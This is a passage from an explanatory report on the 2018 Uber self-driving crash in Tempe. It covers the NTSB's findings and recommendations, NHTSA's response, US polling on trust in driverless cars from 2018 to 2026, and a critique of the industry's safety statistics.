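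Uber ATG employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager responsible only for safety. Its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also managed safety. Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, said that "safety starts at the top," CollisionWeek reported.

### Probable cause

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system, because of visual distraction by a personal cell phone throughout the trip. It named three contributing failures at Uber ATG:

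- inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks
- ineffective oversight of vehicle operators
- a lack of adequate ways to deal with operators' automation complacency.

It called these "all a consequence of its inadequate safety culture". Herzberg also contributed to the crash by crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired, and the Arizona Department of Transportation contributed by not sufficiently overseeing automated vehicle testing.

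Herzberg's blood contained methamphetamine at a level that strongly indicated impairment. The investigators could not tell whether she failed to see the car, misjudged its speed or expected it to brake, so they said only that the drug may have affected her decision to cross. Signs on the median directed pedestrians to the crosswalk, 380 feet away. The median also had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath, and the city later replaced the bricks with rocks.

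Arizona required no application or safety plan from companies that tested with a person in the car. By November 2019 only Uber had lost its permission to test, and the state had not changed these requirements, so other developers could still test there as Uber had.

The NTSB's statement of probable cause does not mention the software's failure to recognize Herzberg. The NTSB expected a system under development to make mistakes, and it judged Uber on whether the company had guarded against them. Classifying crashes by probable cause would therefore put this one under human error, which the coalition said self-driving cars would eliminate, even though software was driving and failed to predict Herzberg's path.

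### What Uber changed

Uber resumed testing on public roads on 20 December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. By then it had changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changed and to allow for pedestrians crossing mid-block. It had also removed action suppression and let the car brake hard to soften a crash. To address the problems that had led Uber to switch off City Safety, its engineers changed the frequency of their own radars and worked with Volvo to rank the braking commands, so the system could stay on.

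Uber also put a second person back in each car and installed a camera that chimed when the driver looked away for several seconds. It created a separate safety department and, in November 2018, filed a safety self-assessment with NHTSA. In Uber's own simulation of the Tempe crash, the new software identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. The simulation was a limited test because the engineers already knew what had gone wrong.

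The NTSB said the changes began to address the problems. Sumwalt said Uber had embraced the lessons of the crash, according to Transport Topics (2019). FreightWaves' *Uber's "inadequate safety culture" contributed to fatal crash* reports that a spokesperson expressed the company's regret over Herzberg's death.

### Six recommendations

The NTSB made six recommendations to four organizations.

- **NHTSA (two):** Require a safety self-assessment from every company that tests or plans to test an automated driving system on public roads. Evaluate these reports continually, and determine whether they include appropriate safeguards, such as monitoring operators' attention.
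- **Arizona (two):** Require developers to apply for permission to test, with a plan for managing the risks of crashes and inattentive operators. Have a group of experts evaluate each application before granting a permit.
- **The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (one):** Tell the states what happened in Tempe, and encourage them to adopt the same two measures.
- **Uber ATG (one):** Finish setting up a safety management system, a company-wide method for finding and controlling risks.

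Only 16 developers had filed a self-assessment under the voluntary system, while California alone had approved 62 permits for testing with an operator by January 2019. The two groups may not overlap exactly, but the gap is wide. The reports also varied in quality, and some "read like marketing brochures", said Ensar Becic, an NTSB investigator quoted in The Truth About Cars' *Regulators, Mount Up* (2019). Jennifer Homendy, a board member, suggested "A Vision For Lax Safety" as a new name for NHTSA's guidance, *A Vision for Safety*.

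Pennsylvania's experience suggests that reviewing test plans can reveal gaps. The state began these reviews after the crash, under a voluntary process, and all six developers testing there applied. It asked each for more documents or explanation before granting a permit. It is less clear whether such reviews prevent crashes, and the NTSB acknowledged that no comprehensive study had measured how well state rules worked.

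The recommendations conflicted with much of the policy the coalition had been promoting. The coalition wanted vehicle standards left to the federal government. But the NTSB found that no federal standards existed for automated driving and that NHTSA did not appear to be planning any, so it urged the states to review testing themselves. Under the AV START Act, a state that refused a permit because it doubted a system's safety might have faced a legal challenge.

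The bill would have made safety self-assessment reports mandatory, as the NTSB later recommended, but it would not have let testing depend on a review of them. The NTSB wanted NHTSA to judge whether a company's safeguards were good enough, and argued in its report that federal approval of a safety plan could serve as a minimum safeguard. Transportation for America, an advocacy group, wrongly described the bill's assessments as merely "voluntary" in *"Voluntary safety assessments" for automated vehicles will result in more deaths*.

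One search found no statement by the coalition on the NTSB's findings, which is only weak evidence that the group made none.

### NHTSA declines

The Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing on automated vehicles on 20 November 2019, the day after the NTSB's board meeting. In *Highly Automated Vehicles*, Sumwalt (2019) told the senators that Uber had improved but that the NTSB was still concerned about the safety culture of the many other companies running similar tests. He asked for mandatory self-assessments and a federal process for evaluating them.

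James Owens, NHTSA's acting administrator, defended a slower approach. "If we establish standards too quickly, we run the risk of stymying innovation," he said, according to FreightWaves' *Regulators waver on autonomous vehicle crash safety oversight*. He promised to consider the recommendations carefully.

Owens replied on 6 March 2020 that NHTSA knew of no consensus among developers on how to evaluate the information in self-assessments (NHTSA, 2020). The agency called the voluntary approach "the best and quickest way" to advance transparency and safety, and did not consider mandatory reports appropriate "at this time". It offered to reconsider once there was more agreement, and asked the NTSB to classify its reply as acceptable.

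NHTSA had a point about measurement, and Sumwalt himself had told the Senate that it was hard to devise a "vision test" for automated cars. But an evaluator could have noticed many of Uber's failings without one, just by asking who was in charge of safety, how often supervisors checked the recordings, and what would stop the car if its only operator looked away. A company could have given misleading answers, and nobody can know whether a review in 2017 would have saved Herzberg. Still, the lack of an agreed test for software is a weak reason not to examine how a company supervises its staff, and it does not justify letting companies choose whether to file reports.

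By the summer of 2020, 23 of the 66 companies with California testing permits had filed self-assessments, according to FreightWaves' *Uber AV crash spotlights federal inaction on safety*. In a July letter about an NTSB recommendation on school buses, NHTSA confirmed that it did not evaluate the reports it received.

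## Safety claims and public trust, 2018 to 2026

Sage and colleagues reported that two-thirds of Americans were uncomfortable with the idea of riding in a self-driving car even before the Tempe crash, according to a Reuters/Ipsos poll released in late January 2018.

After the crash, RTInsights' *Is American Consumer Support For Self-Driving Cars Dying?* described a year of falling support. It listed the share of people willing to ride as 44 percent in a Pew Research Center poll of May 2017, 25 percent in a Gallup poll that October, 27 percent in the January Reuters poll and 21 percent in a later Brookings Institution survey. These pollsters asked different questions, so their results do not form a trend. AAA, a federation of motoring clubs, asked the same question each time and found that fear was falling during 2017.

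### AAA's question before and after the crash

In its surveys, AAA groups US drivers by whether they would trust a fully self-driving vehicle to drive them, would be afraid to ride in one, or are unsure.

| Survey | Afraid to ride | Events and changes since the previous survey |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% | |
| December 2017 | 63% | General Motors reports six crashes in a month, and says its cars caused none |
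| April 2018 | 73% | Uber and Tesla deaths in March |
| January 2019 | 71% | |
| January 2020 | About 60% | AAA changes its method |
| 2021 | 54% | |
| 2022 | 55% | |
| 2023 | 68% | Crashes that AAA blames on over-reliance on existing technology |
| January 2024 | 66% | Cruise crash in October 2023 |
| 2025 | 61% | |

The early numbers appear in Korosec (2018), *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn*, and the numbers for 2021 to 2024 appear in Teslarati (2024).

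The ten-point rise after the crash is probably too large to be chance. Hawkins reports in *Self-driving car crashes put a dent in consumer trust, poll says* that AAA interviewed 1,014 people in April. A survey of that size has a margin of error of about four points, or nearly six for the difference between two such surveys. The share who were afraid rose most among millennials, from 49 to 64 percent, according to AAA's *American Trust in Autonomous Vehicle Slips* (2018). The same survey asked about walking or cycling near a self-driving car, which is closer to Herzberg's situation than riding in one, and 63 percent of adults said they would feel less safe.

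It is harder to say how much of the rise the Uber crash caused. Insurance Journal's *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (2018) noted that a driver also died in a Tesla Model X in California that March. AAA conducted its survey after both deaths, and many people may not have distinguished Uber's prototype from a Tesla with driver assistance.

Fear had also dropped 15 points during 2017, and even after the crash it was lower than at the start of that year. The crash may have undone most of a real gain in confidence, or the December survey may have been unusually favorable. AAA offered both interpretations of its January 2019 survey of 1,008 adults. Its press release, *Three in Four Americans Remain Afraid of Fully Self-Driving Vehicles* (2019), said attitudes "have not rebounded" after the previous year's incidents, while an AAA fact sheet (2019) described feelings as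 mostly unchanged over several years. Greg Brannon, AAA's director of automotive engineering, suggested in the fact sheet that attention to incidents might be sustaining the fear, or that people simply feared the unknown.

In 2020, AAA switched from telephone interviews to a panel of 1,301 people who mostly answered online, and its *Consumer Sentiment on Automated Vehicles* (2020) warned against direct comparison with earlier years. That year, 28 percent of respondents were unsure, compared with 7 percent in April 2018. People may find it easier to choose "unsure" on a screen than to say it to an interviewer, so the apparent fall in fear is weak evidence that trust recovered.

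Fear of self-driving cars rose more in 2023 than after the Tempe crash. Mark Jenkins of AAA connected the 13-point increase with high-profile crashes in which people had relied too much on "current vehicle technologies", according to South Florida Sun Times' *Fear Of Self-Driving Cars On The Rise* (2023), which suggests driver assistance more than driverless cars. In October 2023, a driverless taxi from Cruise, General Motors' automated-vehicle company, struck a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had just hit, and dragged her along the street. That was months after the 2023 survey, so it cannot explain the increase. Fear did not rise in AAA's next survey, conducted from 11 to 16 January 2024.

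In a 2025 AAA survey of 888 adults, 53 percent of drivers said they would not choose to ride in a driverless taxi, according to Kelley Blue Book. The radio station KQAK reported that 13 percent would trust a self-driving vehicle and 26 percent were unsure. The survey had a margin of error of 4.4 percentage points.

### Other polls, to 2026

A second survey series avoids AAA's change of method. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) draws on about 2,000 people a year. Researchers showed respondents a video about the levels of automation and asked how much they would trust each level to avoid a crash. They then analyzed the answers of licensed drivers who reported at least some understanding of the video.

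Drivers' trust in Levels 4 and 5, which the coalition preferred, fell between 2019 and 2025, while their trust in Level 2 rose. A Level 2 car steers and controls its speed, but a person must supervise it. Drivers also became less comfortable with the idea of a Level 5 taxi and more comfortable with a Level 5 subway or train. The data begin after the Tempe crash, so they cannot show its immediate effect.

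Gallup's results also suggest that people have not become more confident in driverless cars as they have become more familiar with them. Gallup began a telephone poll of 1,503 adults five weeks after Herzberg's death, and 18 percent considered fully driverless vehicles the safest option on the road (*Self-Driving Cars*, 2018). James reports in *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest* that the share was 13 percent by October 2025. Over the same period, the share who expected driverless cars to be common within five years rose from 19 to 31 percent.

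In February 2026 the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 adults how comfortable they would be riding in a driverless car. Seventy-one percent said not too comfortable or not at all comfortable (Bishop 2026, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*). That share is close to the two-thirds in the Reuters/Ipsos poll eight years earlier, though the questions probably differed.

People who have ridden in a driverless car are much more positive about them. In the Pew survey, 40 percent of past riders said they would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one, compared with 5 percent of everyone else. In a survey of 8,567 adults from February and March 2026, Batur and Pendyala found that past riders were about three times as likely to feel comfortable, including when walking or cycling near a driverless car. A good ride may well reassure people, but people who already felt comfortable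 were also more likely to ride, and neither survey followed the same people before and after their first trip.

### The coalition's answer

In September 2019, eighteen months after the crash, the coalition's counsel, Ariel Wolf, spoke for it in Gangitano (2019), *Industry Spends Big To Sell Safety Of Driverless Cars*. Uber had spent nearly $1.3 million on lobbying in the first half of that year. General Motors, which was not a founder of the coalition, had spent more than $5.3 million. Jason Levine of the Center for Auto Safety said the public remained skeptical of manufacturers' assurances despite this spending.

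Wolf's response to the accidents was "to look at the baseline" of more than 35,000 deaths on US roads the year before. "We know that 94 percent of them were caused by human error," Wolf said. The coalition's members were still developing and testing their cars, and Wolf said they were doing so as safely and thoroughly as possible.

David Strickland had used nearly the same numbers before the House in 2017. They show how dangerous human driving is, which was a fair reason to develop an alternative, but they don't show how a particular company tested its cars. The NTSB faulted Uber's testing two months after the interview. The coalition had said that all its members tested carefully, but it gave the public no way to check.

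### What the 94 percent measured

The 94 percent figure comes from NHTSA's National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey. Investigators examined 5,470 crashes from 2005 to 2007 and assigned each a "critical reason", often the last failure in the chain of events leading to the crash. They assigned that reason to a driver in about 94 percent of crashes. In its summary, NHTSA cautioned against interpreting the critical reason as the cause of the crash or as a finding of fault.

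A crash in which the driver braked too late on a badly lit road, in a car with poor headlights, would count toward the 94 percent, even though better lighting or automatic braking might have prevented it.

Wolf's version also applied the percentage to deaths, whereas the survey covered crashes of varying severity. The survey included only crashes that occurred between 6 a.m. and midnight and damaged a car or other light vehicle badly enough to require towing. A car that kills a pedestrian can often still be driven, so the survey would have missed many crashes like the one in Tempe.

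In 2020 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research group, used the survey's data to estimate how many crashes automated cars might prevent. It concluded that better perception and freedom from problems such as drowsiness would prevent only about a third. Many of the others involved choices such as speeding, so automated cars could prevent more than a third if their designers put safety ahead of speed and convenience. But the estimate assumed that the technology would work, and automated systems can fail in ways that people do not, as Uber's did in Tempe.

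NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy publicly objected to the 94 percent claim in January 2022. She considered it misleading because it blamed drivers and relieved others, including the Department of Transportation, of responsibility for safety. The NTSB's report on the Tempe crash illustrates her point, since it identified factors beyond the operator's distraction.

### One death in about three million miles

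Critics could also misuse numbers. In 2016, the United States had 1.16 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven, or one per 86 million miles, according to Insurance Institute for Highway Safety figures in Streetsblog New York City's *If Self-Driving Cars Aren’t Safer Than Human Drivers*. Uber's cars had driven only a few million miles in self-driving mode by the time of the crash. They passed 2 million in September 2017 and were adding a million every 100 days, which implies a total of nearly 4 million. Another count suggests they reached 2 million only at the end of 2017, which would put the total just under 3 million.

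One death in 3 million miles is 33 per 100 million, about 29 times the human rate. But a rate based on a single event is very uncertain. The Poisson distribution, which describes the number of rare and independent events to expect at a constant average rate, gives a range for it:

- If Uber's cars had been safe enough to cause an average of 0.025 deaths in 3 million miles, there would still have been a 2.5 percent chance of at least one.
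- If they had been dangerous enough to cause an average of 5.57 deaths, there would still have been a 2.5 percent chance of no more than one.

One death in 3 million miles gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.8 to 186 deaths per 100 million miles. At 4 million miles, the interval is 0.6 to 139. Uber's cars might have been anywhere from slightly safer than the average driver to more than 100 times as dangerous.

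Some critics have said that self-driving cars are 192 times as dangerous as human drivers. At that ratio, Uber's rate would be about 223 deaths per 100 million miles, which is above the top of the interval.

The death was still some evidence against Uber. If its cars had been as safe as the average driver, the chance of at least one death in 3 million miles would have been 1 − e^(−3/86), or 3.4 percent. That chance rises to about 9 percent if the calculation includes the roughly 5 million test miles Waymo had driven by then. The NTSB's account of how the software worked and how Uber supervised its operators is far more informative about the danger than the number of deaths.

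By the same arithmetic, a company would have needed about 258 million miles without a death to be 95 percent confident that its cars killed fewer people per mile than human drivers did. At its pace in late 2017, Uber's fleet would have taken about 70 years to drive that far. Amnon Shashua of Mobileye had talked to Sage and colleagues about cars 1,000 times safer than human drivers, which would take about 258 billion miles to demonstrate in this way. When Strickland told Congress in 2017 that self-driving cars were "very likely" to reduce fatal crashes, no developer had driven close to enough miles to prove it.

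### Better crash data

In June 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, which created a federal record that did not exist at the time of the Tempe crash. NHTSA loosened some of the requirements in 2025. The NTSB had asked NHTSA to evaluate companies' safeguards, but the order only requires companies to report crashes. It also does not require them to report every mile driven, so the crash reports alone are not enough to compare companies' crash rates.

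Waymo has published mileage as well as crashes. A 2025 study by its own researchers, in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, covered 56.7 million miles that its cars drove with nobody behind the wheel through January 2025. The cars had 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than the study's benchmark for human drivers. This is much better evidence than the coalition gave Congress in 2017, and it addresses the kind of crash that killed Herzberg. However, it applies only to Waymo, and the distance was too short to establish the rate of deaths, because average human drivers would have caused fewer than one death over the same number of miles.

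Crash rates also leave out dangerous driving that hurts nobody. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety cites incidents that the safety researcher Philip Koopman collected in 2025, in which robotaxis passed stopped school buses with their stop signs extended and drove through active police scenes. The foundation thinks coverage of such incidents may have contributed to the public's doubts, though its survey did not test this.
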